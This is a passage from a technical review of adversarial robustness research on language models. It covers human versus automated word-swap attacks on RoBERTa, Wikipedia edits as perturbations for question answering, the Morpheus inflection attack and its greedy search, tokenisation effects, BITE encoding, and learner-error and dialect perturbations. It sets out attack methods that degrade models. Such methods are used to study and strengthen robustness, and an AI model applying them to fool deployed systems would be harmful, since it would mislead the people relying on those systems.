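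A simpler explanation is that Dyrmishi and colleagues may have reversed the meaning of the answers. The survey question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" should mean that the text has no errors. Readers suspected 44.6% of the texts filed under "yes" and 73.0% of those filed under "no". If "yes" has the same meaning in these results, readers were more suspicious of bad grammar, as one would expect. Dyrmishi and colleagues interpret the figures as if "yes" meant that the text had errors, and do not explain how they coded the answers.

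Reversed coding would also explain why CLARE and BERT-Attack swap places. Across the nine attacks, the two sets of error rates have a correlation of about −0.9, although both are meant to measure bad grammar. It would also explain why readers apparently saw fewer errors when an attack had changed more words, while LanguageTool found more. The two sets of rates come from different texts, so they need not match exactly, but a single coding mistake seems more likely than three separate odd results. The raw answers are public, so someone could check. The 40.6% figure is not in doubt, because it comes from asking readers directly whether the altered text introduced errors.

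### People as attackers

Programs may be bad at choosing words. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could fool a model with swaps that keep the meaning and read well. The study used 43 Mechanical Turk workers and 170 IMDB reviews, with RoBERTa as the target model.

The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any. The screen coloured each word by its importance to RoBERTa's prediction and showed how the prediction changed after every replacement. Each worker first practised, which included attacking reviews without having to preserve anything, and then attacked four reviews while trying to keep the meaning and grammar. The last task took 111 minutes on average. The workers' success rate was 86% without the meaning and grammar constraints and 48.8% with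 them. Academic researchers in language processing did even worse.

Mozes and colleagues ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews and had other people rate the results for sentiment and naturalness. The table shows the average drop in naturalness from the original, on a five-point scale. Both this drop and the query counts are for successful examples that kept their sentiment.

| | Success rate | Successful examples that kept their sentiment | Queries per example | Fall in naturalness | Texts with more grammar errors |
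|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 0.50 | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | −0.16 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 0.67 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 0.20 | 92.4% |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 0.17 | 22.4% |

People's edits did not differ significantly from the programs' in naturalness, but people were much worse at keeping the sentiment. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that they fooled RoBERTa while keeping the sentiment in only about 28% of reviews. The workers were told to preserve the meaning, but the interface showed them which words to change and rewarded them for moving the prediction, so their search had the same side effects as a program's.

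Mozes and colleagues emphasise how few queries people needed, but their count excludes the queries used for the colouring, which takes one per word. A 200-word review would need 200 queries before the worker had changed anything, which is not far below BAE's total.

One reviewer wrote that "it boggles the mind" how big-name stars could be in "one of the dullest movies" the reviewer had ever seen. A worker changed "boggles" to "amazes" and "dullest" to "simplest". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and PSO changed it to "deepest". Raters still gave all three versions a very negative sentiment score, presumably because the rest of the review was hostile. But "neatest" and "deepest" turn the complaint into something close to praise, so a whole-text sentiment rating can miss a reversal in a single sentence. This may partly explain why BAE's examples kept their sentiment 82% of the time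 here but kept their label only 55.4% of the time in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, where the texts were short and the changes heavier.

### Edits from Wikipedia

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, tested models that answer questions about a passage. They used edits that people had made for their own reasons, not to fool a model. Many datasets for this task take their passages from Wikipedia, which keeps every past version of its articles.

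For each article in a dataset, their program compared every version with the next one and collected the paragraphs that an editor had modified. It kept a pair if both versions were longer than 500 characters. When the earlier version matched a passage in the dataset, the program replaced the passage with the later version and left the questions unchanged. It kept a passage only if the listed answers to at least one question still appeared in the new text. If several edits matched, it picked one at random.

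Wu and colleagues tested 42 models on nine datasets. The models ranged from BERT-style models to GPT-4o and DeepSeek's 7B chat model, and none is newer than 2024. The table shows how far scores fell relative to the original passages. For the BERT-style models and Flan-T5, a Google model that generates text, the score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. For the other models, it is the proportion of replies that contain a correct answer.

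| Passages | Models | Relative fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| All matching passages in SQuAD, a standard dataset | 16 relatives of BERT | 0.2–1.5% |
| The same | Flan-T5 and several larger models | From a gain of 0.4% to a fall of 5.4% |
| Two "challenge" sets from SQuAD | Flan-T5 and 22 larger models | 4.4–28.3% |
| Seven other datasets | 13 larger models | 3.9–22.2% (averages for each dataset) |

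The first two rows are average-case tests, in which ordinary edits did very little harm on SQuAD. The challenge sets are much closer to a worst-case test. The program that built them tried each version of a passage as the "original", chose the direction that made more BERT-related models fail, and discarded the questions on which none of them failed. As a result, some of the "perturbed" passages are the older versions. The largest relative fall was 28.3%, for the weak Falcon-7B, which went from 32.8% to 23.5%. GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other. Because Wu and colleagues chose the questions using other models' failures, these results show that different kinds of model share some weaknesses.

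Performance fell by an average of 22.2% on DROP, a dataset whose questions require counting or arithmetic, with individual models losing between 7.8% and 43.2%. Some of this drop may come from invalid examples, because an editor who updates a figure can change the result of a calculation even if the old answer still appears in the passage. Wu and colleagues checked validity only on SQuAD, where people could still find the correct answer in 86% of 210 edited passages that had caused a model to fail.

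They also sorted the edits by purpose, such as copy editing, adding material, simplification or vandalism, to see which kinds cause failures, but found about the same mix whether or not the models had failed. The location of the edit mattered more. For answerable questions, the sentence with the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where the models stayed correct, but in only 34.5% of the failures.

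The updated version of the study, *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (2026), reports that large models perform better when the prompt includes examples of edited passages, but that there is still no general defence.

### Natural edits and isolated changes

Sorting edits by purpose could hardly have shown which linguistic property caused the failures. Wu and colleagues define copy editing as rephrasing or improving grammar, spelling, tone or punctuation, so this one category covers most of the properties that single-property perturbations are meant to separate. A single edit could also have several purposes. For example, one revision of a passage about construction projects counted as copy editing, reorganisation and simplification.

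Another passage describes how a report's authors divide the work. An editor changed "are responsible for assembling the contributions" to "assemble the contributions", split a long sentence into three, and removed several quotation marks. The editor also added that the lead authors invite the contributing authors. Mistral-7B, a small model, was asked who was responsible for publishing the material. It correctly replied that the original passage didn't mention this, but after the edit it named the coordinating lead authors. The new passage is good English and comes from real use, so it is natural in two of the senses described earlier. But the edit changed sentence structure, word choice, punctuation and meaning together, and any of these could have caused the error.

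A tester could apply the changes one at a time. A version that only splits the long sentence would probably be fluent, and natural in that sense, but it wouldn't be an example of real use, because no editor wrote it.

Some real edits change only one thing. In a passage about Jacksonville, a vandal altered the numeral in one mention of World War II, and two models then answered a question about World War I that they had previously called unanswerable. Collecting only edits like this would give natural and fairly isolated examples, but it would limit the test to whatever Wikipedia's editors and vandals change. Such a collection would probably contain few changes of register, since editors try to keep the register consistent across the encyclopedia.

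Starting from an isolated change, by contrast, can make the text less natural. The Mechanical Turk worker who changed "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" replaced one verb and kept its ending, the sentence structure and roughly the meaning. But English speakers rarely write "amazes the mind". They would write "it amazes me", which also changes the object. If a model fails on the strictly isolated version, the broken idiom may be the cause.

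Real edits are better for estimating how often a deployed system will fail, because they reflect the mixture of changes it will meet. When testers are looking for the cause of a failure, a changed text can sound somewhat odd if they can rule out the oddness as the cause, for instance by trying another replacement that breaks the idiom just as badly. Artificial changes can also help make systems more robust. Wu and colleagues trained relatives of BERT on passages with randomly swapped letters, deleted words and other synthetic damage. The models generally became more robust to real Wikipedia edits, and in some cases this training helped more than training on real edits did.

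## Morpheus: changing only the inflections

Wikipedia's editors rarely change one linguistic property at a time, so testers who want isolated changes usually have to make them themselves. Morpheus, a program from 2020, changes only the inflections of words. It can turn "return" into "returned", but it can't replace "return" with another verb or move it elsewhere in the sentence. TextFooler changed inflections only by accident, as when it turned "film" into "films".

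*It's Morphin' Time!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) presented Morpheus as a test of whether language models treat speakers fairly. English is a second language for two thirds of its speakers, more than 700 million people. Many of them sometimes use the wrong verb form or leave off a plural ending. Some dialects also have their own rules for endings, which the next section covers. A model that fails on such sentences will serve these speakers badly.

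### How the search works

Let $f$ be the target model, $x$ the original text and $y$ the correct answer. The loss $\mathcal{L}(y, f(x))$ measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. Morpheus looks for

$$x' = \underset{x_c}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal{L}(y, f(x_c)),$$

where $x_c$ can be any version of $x$ that differs from it only in inflection. The search works as follows:

1. A tagging program labels the part of speech of each word. Morpheus considers only nouns, verbs and adjectives.
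2. For the first of these words, a second program finds the base form and lists its inflected forms.
3. Morpheus tries each form in the sentence, runs the target model, and keeps the form that raises the loss most. If no form raises it, the word stays as it was.
4. It moves on to the next word, leaving the earlier changes in place.
5. It stops as soon as the model's score for the text falls to zero.
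6. If it reaches the end without this happening, it tries again in reverse order, from the last word to the first.

Morpheus makes a reverse pass because its search is greedy. The most damaging form of an early word may depend on a later word that Morpheus hasn't changed yet, and going backwards lets it try different combinations.

Tan and colleagues also tried choosing the worst form of each word separately, against the original sentence, and then making all the changes together. This lowered the question-answering score of SpanBERT, a relative of BERT trained to predict hidden stretches of text, from 88.5 to 74.4, while the word-by-word search lowered it to 69.5. The damage from changing one ending evidently depends on the other changes, so the interaction term from the first section is not zero here.

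The search takes little computation because English has few inflections. "Return" has four forms (return, returns, returned, returning) and "team" has two. "Be" has eight, which is unusual. TextFooler, by comparison, considers up to 50 neighbours for each word. In the question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?", the forms of the five eligible words can combine in 8 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 ways, if the tagger counts "suspended" as a verb. One greedy pass tries only the 17 forms that differ from the original words.

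Morpheus needs a score that responds to small changes, but it does not need access to the target model's internals. F1, the word-overlap measure usually used for question answering, tends to stay at its maximum for most candidates and then drop suddenly, so it gives the search little guidance. Tan and colleagues therefore used the loss for question answering. For translation, they used the quality score itself, which changes more gradually.

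Each new form must be the same broad part of speech as the original word. In "There's a jumping duck", "duck" is a noun, so Morpheus may try "ducks" but not "ducked". Without this restriction, the scores fell by about another 10% of their original values. Tan and colleagues attribute this further drop mostly to changes of meaning, which would make the extra examples invalid.

### One question, word by word

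In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly answered "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" with "2018". Morpheus changed the question to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and the model predicted that the passage contained no answer.

| Original | After Morpheus | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| is | are | The verb becomes plural |
| suspended | suspended | None |
| team | team | None |
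| scheduled | schedule | The participle loses its ending |
| return | returned | The verb has the wrong form after "to" |

The first change is acceptable in British English, where speakers often say "the team are". The second removes an ending, but it also makes the sentence ambiguous. "Schedule" is a form of the verb, so it passes the part-of-speech restriction, but it is also a noun, and "the suspended team schedule" could mean a timetable that someone has suspended. A reader who takes it that way has to reread the sentence. The third change is a grammatical error that hardly affects the meaning.

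Together, the changes allow eight versions of the question, but the paper gives the model's answers to only two. If Morpheus found this version on its first pass, the model's answer must still have been at least partly correct before "return" became "returned", because otherwise the search would have stopped earlier. This doesn't show whether that change alone would have been enough.

### The results and the random baseline

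Tan and colleagues ran Morpheus on question-answering models and on two systems that translate English news into French. They also ran a random baseline, which gives every noun, verb and adjective a randomly chosen form without querying the target model. The first five rows of the table show F1 on answerable questions from SQuAD, and the last two show BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. Both scores go up to 100.

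| Model | Original text | Random inflections | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 93.14 | 90.90 | 82.79 |
| SpanBERT, trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 91.88 | 91.61 | 82.86 |
| BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 81.19 | 74.13 | 57.47 |
| SpanBERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 88.52 | 84.88 | 69.47 |
| BiDAF, an older network using GloVe vectors | 78.67 | 74.00 | 53.94 |
| Transformer-big (translation) | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 |
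| ConvS2S (translation) | 40.83 | 27.72 | 17.31 |

These models are now several generations old, but the comparison with the baseline is still useful. The earlier attacks in this report were published with only worst-case results. Random inflections lowered the second BERT model's score by 7.1 points, and the search lowered it by another 16.7. For Transformer-big, random inflections lowered the score by 12.8 points and the search by another 9.8. So the translation systems handled unusual inflections badly in general, while the question-answering models mostly failed on particular combinations that the search found.

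The baseline doesn't estimate how the models would do with real learners, who don't choose each inflection at random. It may also understate how much the search adds, because the baseline changes words throughout the text, whereas Morpheus changes a word only if a new form raises the loss and stops once the model has failed.

Part of the fall in BLEU may not be the systems' fault. The human translation keeps the tense and number of the original English. If Morpheus changes "children" to "child" and the system correctly writes the French for one child, BLEU still counts a mismatch. Other failures are beyond dispute. A report about Israeli warplanes and a Syrian port came out as a sentence about the French politician Nicolas Sarkozy, after Morpheus had changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox" to "Foxes". For about 1.4% of the test sentences, Transformer-big simply returned the English. (The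 paper gives this system's relative fall as 56.25%, but its own scores imply 52.3%.)

The gap between the two BERT models comes from their training. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer, so a model trained on it learns to predict "no answer" for some questions. Tan and colleagues found that odd inflections make such models more likely to predict this, as in the example of the suspended team. They suggest that the no-answer option leaves less room around each correct answer, so a smaller change to the question can make the model get it wrong, but they did not test this.

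### Transfer to other models

Examples made to fool one model often fool others too. Tan and colleagues tested the other models on the questions that Morpheus had made against one model. Questions made against SpanBERT (the SQuAD 1.1 version) lowered the score of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 from 81.19 to 70.05, and questions made against BiDAF lowered it to 72.21.

Random inflections had already brought the same model down to 74.13, so the transfer is less substantial than it looks. Across all the pairs of models in the paper, models scored about 1 to 7 points lower on the transferred questions than on randomly inflected ones. Most of the extra damage from the search was therefore specific to the model it targeted. A company that reused Morpheus examples collected for one model to test another would be running something closer to an average-case test than a worst-case one.

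### What readers made of the sentences

To check that the text was plausible and kept its meaning, Tan and colleagues sampled 130 damaging examples from each dataset and had three Mechanical Turk workers assess each. The workers judged whether a native speaker, an experienced second-language speaker, a beginner or no human could have written the sentence, and rated how likely it was to mean the same as the original. One group of workers was open to anyone with a good record on the site, and another consisted of native speakers of American English.

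| | Open group, questions | Open group, news | US native speakers, questions | US native speakers, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human could have written it | 6.4% | 4.4% | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| Same meaning at least "somewhat likely" | 92.8% | 94.1% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| Same meaning "likely" or "highly likely" | 70.0% | 74.6% | 73.3% | 81.0% |

These results are good for an attack that can alter most of the important words in a sentence, but they are a bit generous. Tan and colleagues deliberately listed "second-language speaker" and "beginner" as answers on the form so that people would consider those possibilities, and most people can imagine a beginner writing almost anything. Native speakers judged that a beginner could have written 31.8% of the questions and that an experienced second-language speaker could have written 42.8%. The answers show that the sentences are natural in the sense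 that some group of writers could plausibly produce them, but not that anyone in that group often writes this way.

Nearly half of the implausible examples (48%) involved changing "is" or "are" to "am" or "been". Removing those two forms from the list of candidates would be an easy improvement.

### Fine-tuning for one epoch

Morpheus is too slow to run on a whole training set, so Tan and colleagues used a faster method to make the models more robust. They counted how often each kind of inflection appeared in the successful attacks. They then made four altered copies of every training example, choosing inflections at random in those proportions, and trained the existing model for one more pass through the data.

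After retraining, SpanBERT's score on the old Morpheus questions rose from 69.47 to 85.17, and it still scored 82.76 under a new attack. Its score on the unaltered questions fell slightly, from 88.52 to 86.80. Matching the attack's proportions of inflected forms made little difference, since retraining on altered copies with uniformly random forms raised the score on the old questions to 83.15.

This repair is also the best evidence that the altered questions were valid. If Morpheus had mostly destroyed the information needed to answer them, no amount of training could have brought the score on them within two points of the score on the originals. Training on odd endings alone removed most of the failures, which suggests that unfamiliar endings had caused them, whereas a tester who had used TextFooler would not have known what to train the model on.

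Translation improved less. Transformer-big's BLEU on the old attacks rose from 20.57 to 31.79, but its score on ordinary text fell from 43.16 to 39.84, leaving a gap of about eight points. One would expect some gap if the altered sentences had lost information about tense and number that a translator needs.

### Whether only one property changes

Morpheus holds a lot constant by keeping the root and position of every word, but inflections also carry meaning. In "Who upon arriving gave the original viking settlers a common identity?", it changed "settlers" to "settler" and "identity" to "identities", so the new question is literally about one settler with several identities. A reader who knows the passage will work out what the writer meant, so the answer stays the same.

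Some changes affect word choice as much as grammar, even though the root and part of speech stay the same. Morpheus changed "According to Detroit News" to "Accorded to Detroit News", but "according to" is a fixed phrase that only looks like a verb form, and "accorded to" means "granted to". The program also inflects names, turning "Fox News" into "Foxes News" and the newspaper *New Express* into "New Expresses".

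Changing an inflection can also add a meaning that the attacker did not intend. *A Study of Morphological Robustness of NMT* (Jayanthi and Pratapa, 2021) extended Morpheus to translation from other languages into English. In one German example, meaning "The shootings have not stopped", changing the verb from "haben" to "habe" makes it disagree with its plural subject. The system translated the altered sentence as "The shootings did not stop, he said." German newspapers use "habe" to mark reported speech, which is probably why the system added "he said", so it is hard to say how far the translation is wrong.

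The changes also accumulate, because Morpheus has no limit on how many words it may alter. In translation it will usually work through the whole sentence, since a translation seldom scores zero. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how much this matters in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*. They tested four translation systems released between 2020 and 2022. In one test they switched one randomly chosen noun in each sentence between singular and plural, and in another they ran Morpheus. The table shows the results for English to Spanish, scored by COMET, a neural network trained to match human judgements of translations.

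| System | Fall with one noun changed | Fall under Morpheus | Fall under Morpheus after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 0.97 | 4.25 | 0.50 |
| M2M100 | 0.88 | 4.18 | 0.22 |
| mBART | 0.79 | 3.69 | 0.19 |
| NLLB | 0.66 | 3.40 | 0.19 |

Morpheus lowered the systems' scores four to five times as much as the one-noun test did. The difference comes partly from changing more words, partly from including verbs and adjectives, and partly from the search, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The comparison is also approximate because the systems' scores on unaltered text differ between the two tests, by almost three points for OPUS-MT. The one-noun test comes much closer to changing a single property, and it had only a small effect on these systems.

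Issam and colleagues also investigated why one wrong ending does so little harm by measuring the distance between the systems' internal vectors for the wrong form and for the right one. For noun errors, the distance generally shrank from layer to layer, as if the system were correcting the word from its context. After fine-tuning, it fell almost to zero in most cases. A search that damages several neighbouring words would also remove some of the context this correction relies on, which may be one reason the effects do not simply add up.

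Finally, the search does not follow any real speaker's grammar. Someone who drops the ending of "scheduled" might well drop others, and someone who writes "to returned" might overuse the past tense. But the altered question drops one "-ed" and adds another two words later, because that combination raised the loss. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation, saying that Morpheus finds the errors that hurt the target model, which may not be the ones learners make, so some of its examples are unrealistic.

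### A new ending can mean new tokens

Changing an inflection can also change how a word is split up for a language model, a side effect that a human reader can't see. Before the model receives a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each token with a number. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the word "dogs". One tokeniser may cut it into "dog" and "s", so the model can reuse what it learned about "dog". Another may have "dogs" on its list as a single token, with a number unrelated to the one for "dog". The model then has to learn from its training text that the two are connected.

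Tokenisers choose their lists mostly by frequency, so they often split words without regard to grammar. With a list of 20,000 tokens, a common method called byte pair encoding cuts "climbs" into "clim" and "bs", and "tumbled" into "t" and "umbled". If Morpheus changes "climb" to "climbs", a reader sees one added letter, but the model may receive two fragments instead of one familiar token. The edit may therefore change the tokens as well as the grammar, and either could cause a failure.

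A tester could control for this by using only pairs such as "return" and "returned" where the tokeniser has a single token for each form. This would remove the fragments, but the model would still have to learn that the two tokens are related.

Another approach is to vary the tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 small models with the same design, training data and starting values but different tokenisers. They tested the models on about 5,000 questions, altered in ways that change the tokens but keep the meaning. Models with unusual tokenisers were considerably more robust to these changes than those with standard ones. One of the unusual tokenisers, ByT5, has no word list and splits text almost letter by letter, so adding "-ed" only adds two tokens at the end. The test covers many kinds of change, including typing errors and unusual characters, so the advantage may be larger or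 smaller for inflections alone.

### Base-inflection encoding

*Mind Your Inflections!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) presents base-inflection encoding (BITE), a method meant to remove the problem before the text reaches the tokeniser. BITE replaces each inflected noun, verb or adjective with its base form followed by a symbol for the inflection. For example, "took" becomes "take" plus a symbol for the past tense. An ordinary tokeniser then processes the result.

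With this encoding, "return" and "returned" begin with the same token and differ only in the extra symbol. The original and altered questions about the suspended team would share all their base forms, as long as the tagger recognised "schedule" as a verb.

The table compares models with and without BITE. Each cell gives a model's score before and after an attack by Morpheus, which attacked each model separately. In the last column, Tan and colleagues replaced all the grammar symbols with one meaningless symbol, so the model could tell that a word had an ending but not which one. MultiNLI is an entailment dataset like SNLI.

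| Task | Ordinary tokens | BITE | BITE with the grammar hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions (BERT) | 72.8 → 59.3 | 72.7 → 69.2 | 72.9 → 69.3 |
| MultiNLI (BERT) | 83.4 → 58.7 | 83.0 → 76.1 | 82.3 → 80.2 |
| English–German translation | 29.1 → 14.7 | 29.6 → 17.8 | 28.1 → 20.9 |

On MultiNLI, the attack lowered BERT's score by 24.7 points with ordinary tokens, 6.9 with BITE and 2.1 with the grammar hidden. BITE still gives BERT every wrong ending as a symbol, so it should have helped much less if the wrong grammar had been the main problem. Most of the drop seems to have come from BERT failing to recognise the changed word as a form of the original. That would be a fault in how the model processes word forms, and little evidence of how well it handles tense or number.

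One weakness in this reasoning is that BERT was not trained on the grammar symbols until the researchers adapted it to each task, so it may have learned to make little use of them. The translation system was trained with the symbols from the start, and there BITE removed less than a fifth of the damage.

Hiding the inflections from the models made them more robust on two of the three tasks, but it lowered the translation system's score on ordinary text by 1.5 points compared with full BITE. Translation depends on information that inflections carry, such as tense. A model could become robust to inflections by ignoring them, so maximising this robustness is not a good goal.

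Tan and colleagues also compared BITE with the earlier remedy of fine-tuning on altered text. BITE did better in some cases without any extra training, though the fine-tuned models did better on ordinary text. Tan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works less well on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the fine-tuned model scored 83.87 under attack on familiar MultiNLI texts and 75.77 on unfamiliar ones. But the same model scored 83.86 without an attack, and Morpheus should not be able to raise a model's accuracy. The 83.87 is therefore probably a mistake, and the conclusion depends on it.

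The claim that BITE helps with dialects is weaker than it appears. BERT's perplexity, a variant of the measure based on filling gaps, fell with BITE from 92.6 to 52.7 on posts from a forum in Singapore and from 13.9 to 9.8 on interviews with African Americans. But perplexity is an average per token, and BITE adds a token for every inflected word. The totals before averaging, given in the paper's appendix, are slightly worse with BITE in both cases. Tan and colleagues argue that dividing by the original number of words would be unfair to BITE because its sequences are longer, but the whole improvement comes from dividing by the larger number of tokens.

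BITE also depends on a tagger that may itself make mistakes on ungrammatical text. In "it could turns out even better", the tagger tagged "turns" as an uninflected noun, so BITE left it unchanged.

### Tests on newer models

A search found no tests that change only inflections in the input to language models from 2025 or 2026. In 2025, Issam and colleagues attacked older systems built only for translation.

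Broader tests give some idea of what to expect. *Brittlebench* found that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, lost about as much accuracy as openly available models when individual words in a prompt changed. *LANTERN* (2026) reports an average loss of 2.85% on a test of following instructions, and found that models trained to follow instructions were more robust than models without this training. Both papers either mix inflection with other properties or leave it out. *FLUKE* (2025), covered in a separate section below, includes GPT-5 and tests changes within words, but these changes form new words instead of new inflections. In its review of earlier research, *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes GPT-4 as somewhat tolerant of mistakes in verb forms.

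Current models were trained on far more text by learners and dialect speakers than BERT was, so random inflections would probably do them little harm. How they would handle a search like Morpheus's is less clear, since SpanBERT lost only 0.3 points to random inflections in one test and 9 to Morpheus. Testing this would take perhaps twenty or thirty queries for a short question. The main obstacle is that many commercial models return answers without probabilities, so the search would have to rely on a score like F1, which provides little information to guide it.

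## Learner errors and dialect grammar: applying one documented rule at a time

Morpheus picks the word endings that most reduce a model's performance, so nobody knows how often real writers produce the same combinations. Other researchers copy errors that students made in marked essays, or apply rules that linguists have documented in dialects such as African American English. Applying one such rule at a time changes very little of a sentence, and there is evidence that people use the resulting form.

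### Eight kinds of learner error

In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) took their errors from NUCLE, a collection of student essays from the National University of Singapore with every mistake tagged and corrected. On average, about 6% of the words in a NUCLE sentence are wrong. The researchers added eight common kinds of error to clean text, either at random or with a search.

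In random placement, the program picks a kind of error in proportion to its frequency in the NUCLE essays, finds a position where the sentence's grammar allows it, and draws a replacement. For articles, prepositions and linking words, it is more likely to draw the substitutions that students made most often.

The worst-case search ignores these frequencies. Like TextFooler, it ranks the words and changes them one at a time. It changes at most 15% of the words. The table shows the attack success rates.

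| Task | BERT, random | BERT, search | RoBERTa, random | RoBERTa, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 3.7% | 31.3% | 3.0% | 20.5% |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 6.6% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 20.7% |
| Whether a passage answers a question | 2.3% | 25.4% | 1.9% | 19.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 4.7% | 33.5% | 3.5% | 31.1% |

In most cases, the search did five to eleven times as much damage as random placement, although it changed fewer words (7–10% compared with 13–15%). Random placement itself changed over twice as many words as the students got wrong, so errors at their natural rate would probably do even less harm.

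Yin and colleagues also counted how often each kind of error appeared in successful attacks. The last column below combines their counts for BERT on three of the tasks.

| Kind of error | Possible replacements | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice | Ten synonyms from WordNet | 44.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | A present-tense verb with or without its "-s" | 20.7% |
| Article or determiner | "a", "an", "the" or nothing | 9.0% |
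| Verb form | Present, past, progressive or perfect | 8.1% |
| Preposition | About 30 prepositions, or nothing | 7.0% |
| Noun number | Singular or plural | 4.7% |
| Linking word | Words such as "and", "because" and "which", or nothing | 3.1% |
| Word order | An adverb trades places with a neighbouring word | 2.8% |

Nearly half of the changes were to word choice rather than grammar. Their replacements came from WordNet instead of the essays, like those of PWWS, the attack that changed a politician's "blood" to "lineage". The success rates therefore combine the effects of grammatical errors and an ordinary synonym attack, and the paper has no run without the synonyms.

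Yin and colleagues' search can try ten synonyms for a word but only one alternative for a verb's agreement, so word choice errors would appear more often even if each did no more harm than an agreement error. This weakens their claim that word choice is the most harmful kind of error. Comparing agreement with noun number is fairer, because both kinds of error usually add or remove an "-s" and offer one alternative per word. Agreement errors appeared over four times as often as noun number errors, although most sentences contain more nouns than present-tense verbs.

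A simple classifier that used the vectors from one of BERT's middle layers could tell whether a sentence contained one of these agreement errors with 95.3% accuracy. Evidently, a model's vectors can contain the information that a verb is wrong even when the model gives the wrong answer. For word-order errors, which rarely appeared in the attacks, the best accuracy was 73.8%.

The attacked sentences often contain several errors at once. In one news report, "the week that ended June 15, compared with" became "the workweek that ended Junes 15, liken with", which changes two word choices and the number of one noun. A student seems unlikely to write "Junes 15". Two of the researchers labelled 200 attacked texts and gave about 88% their original label, so roughly one in eight may be invalid.

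### One error per sentence

The translation study by Issam and colleagues comes closer to a single-property test. Besides the noun test in the previous section, it included tests that changed one article or one preposition in each sentence. The sentences came from European Parliament debates, and the replacements followed the frequencies in a collection of learners' errors.

One wrong article in an English sentence lowered the four systems' COMET scores for translation into Spanish by 0.74 to 1.15 points, and one wrong preposition lowered them by 0.79 to 1.36. After fine-tuning on sentences with the same kind of error, a wrong article lowered scores by at most 0.06, but a wrong preposition still lowered them by 0.20 to 0.29. Fine-tuning on correct sentences from the same debates helped far less, so the improvement came from training on the errors and not just from training on more parliamentary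 speech.

Some of the remaining loss from prepositions may not reflect translation errors. Changing a preposition can change a sentence's meaning, as in "the report on the committee" and "the report from the committee", and COMET, like BLEU, can penalise a faithful translation of the altered sentence.

Issam and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer of the encoder, the part of the system that reads the English, to detect the wrong word from its vector. Detection improved over roughly the first half of the encoder and then levelled off. In the fine-tuned systems it worsened in the later layers, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning makes the vectors for the wrong and right words almost the same. The researchers conclude that the encoder first detects an error and then corrects it.

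The two vectors would move somewhat closer together anyway, as the researchers acknowledge, because both words have the same neighbours and the same role in the sentence. The fine-tuned systems are better evidence of correction, since their vectors converged further in the same contexts. Prepositions were again an exception. In the systems without this fine-tuning, the vectors for the right and wrong prepositions converged and then moved apart again, as one would expect if the two sentences meant different things.

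The researchers also looked for the responsible attention heads, the components that pass information between words. They switched off one head at a time and measured how far the wrong word's vector was from the correct word's vector. The heads that mattered most for article errors drew mainly on nearby adjectives and nouns, and those for noun errors drew on adjectives and determiners. This makes sense, since the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Wrong noun endings were much easier to detect in French than in English, probably because French articles and adjectives show number too.

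### Multi-VALUE: rules from an atlas of English

"He speak English" breaks a rule of Standard American English, but it is grammatical for many speakers of African American English, so from them it is a dialect feature, not an error. A learner who wrote the same sentence would be making a mistake, but the target model receives the same text in either case.

The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE) catalogues 235 grammatical features and records how common each one is in some 75 varieties. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) turns 189 of these features into rules that a program can apply to standard English text, and it covers 50 dialects.

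The program first parses the sentence, labelling each word's part of speech and working out which words depend on which. A rule applies only where the parse contains a particular pattern. Colloquial Singapore English, for example, has a passive formed with "give". The rule for this passive requires a passive verb, its subject and a phrase with "by" that names who did the action. It keeps the subject, then puts "give", the doer and the base form of the verb after it, so "The window was broken by the boy" becomes "The window give the boy break".

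To imitate a whole dialect, the program applies that dialect's rules in sequence. It applies a rule at every opportunity if the atlas lists the feature as obligatory, 60% of the time if the feature is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare. These rates are heuristics, and 30% is high for a rare feature, so the output does not show how often speakers use each form. To test a single property, a tester can set one rule to 100% and switch off the others.

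Ziems and colleagues asked 72 speakers of ten dialects to check the output. Three people saw each altered sentence beside its original and marked any change that seemed ungrammatical. Of the 92 rules judged on at least five different sentences, by majority vote 74 were right more than 95% of the time, and none was right less than 81% of the time.

This is good for an automatic method, but the coverage was uneven. About half of the rules had too few examples to give a result. Twenty-nine of the speakers used Chicano English, only one used urban African American English, and none used Singapore English. Accuracy was also lower for whole questions than for single rules. The speakers found 82.7% of the Chicano English questions correct but only 66.1% of the Indian English ones, which contain more changes and so more chances for error.

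### "She is always studying"

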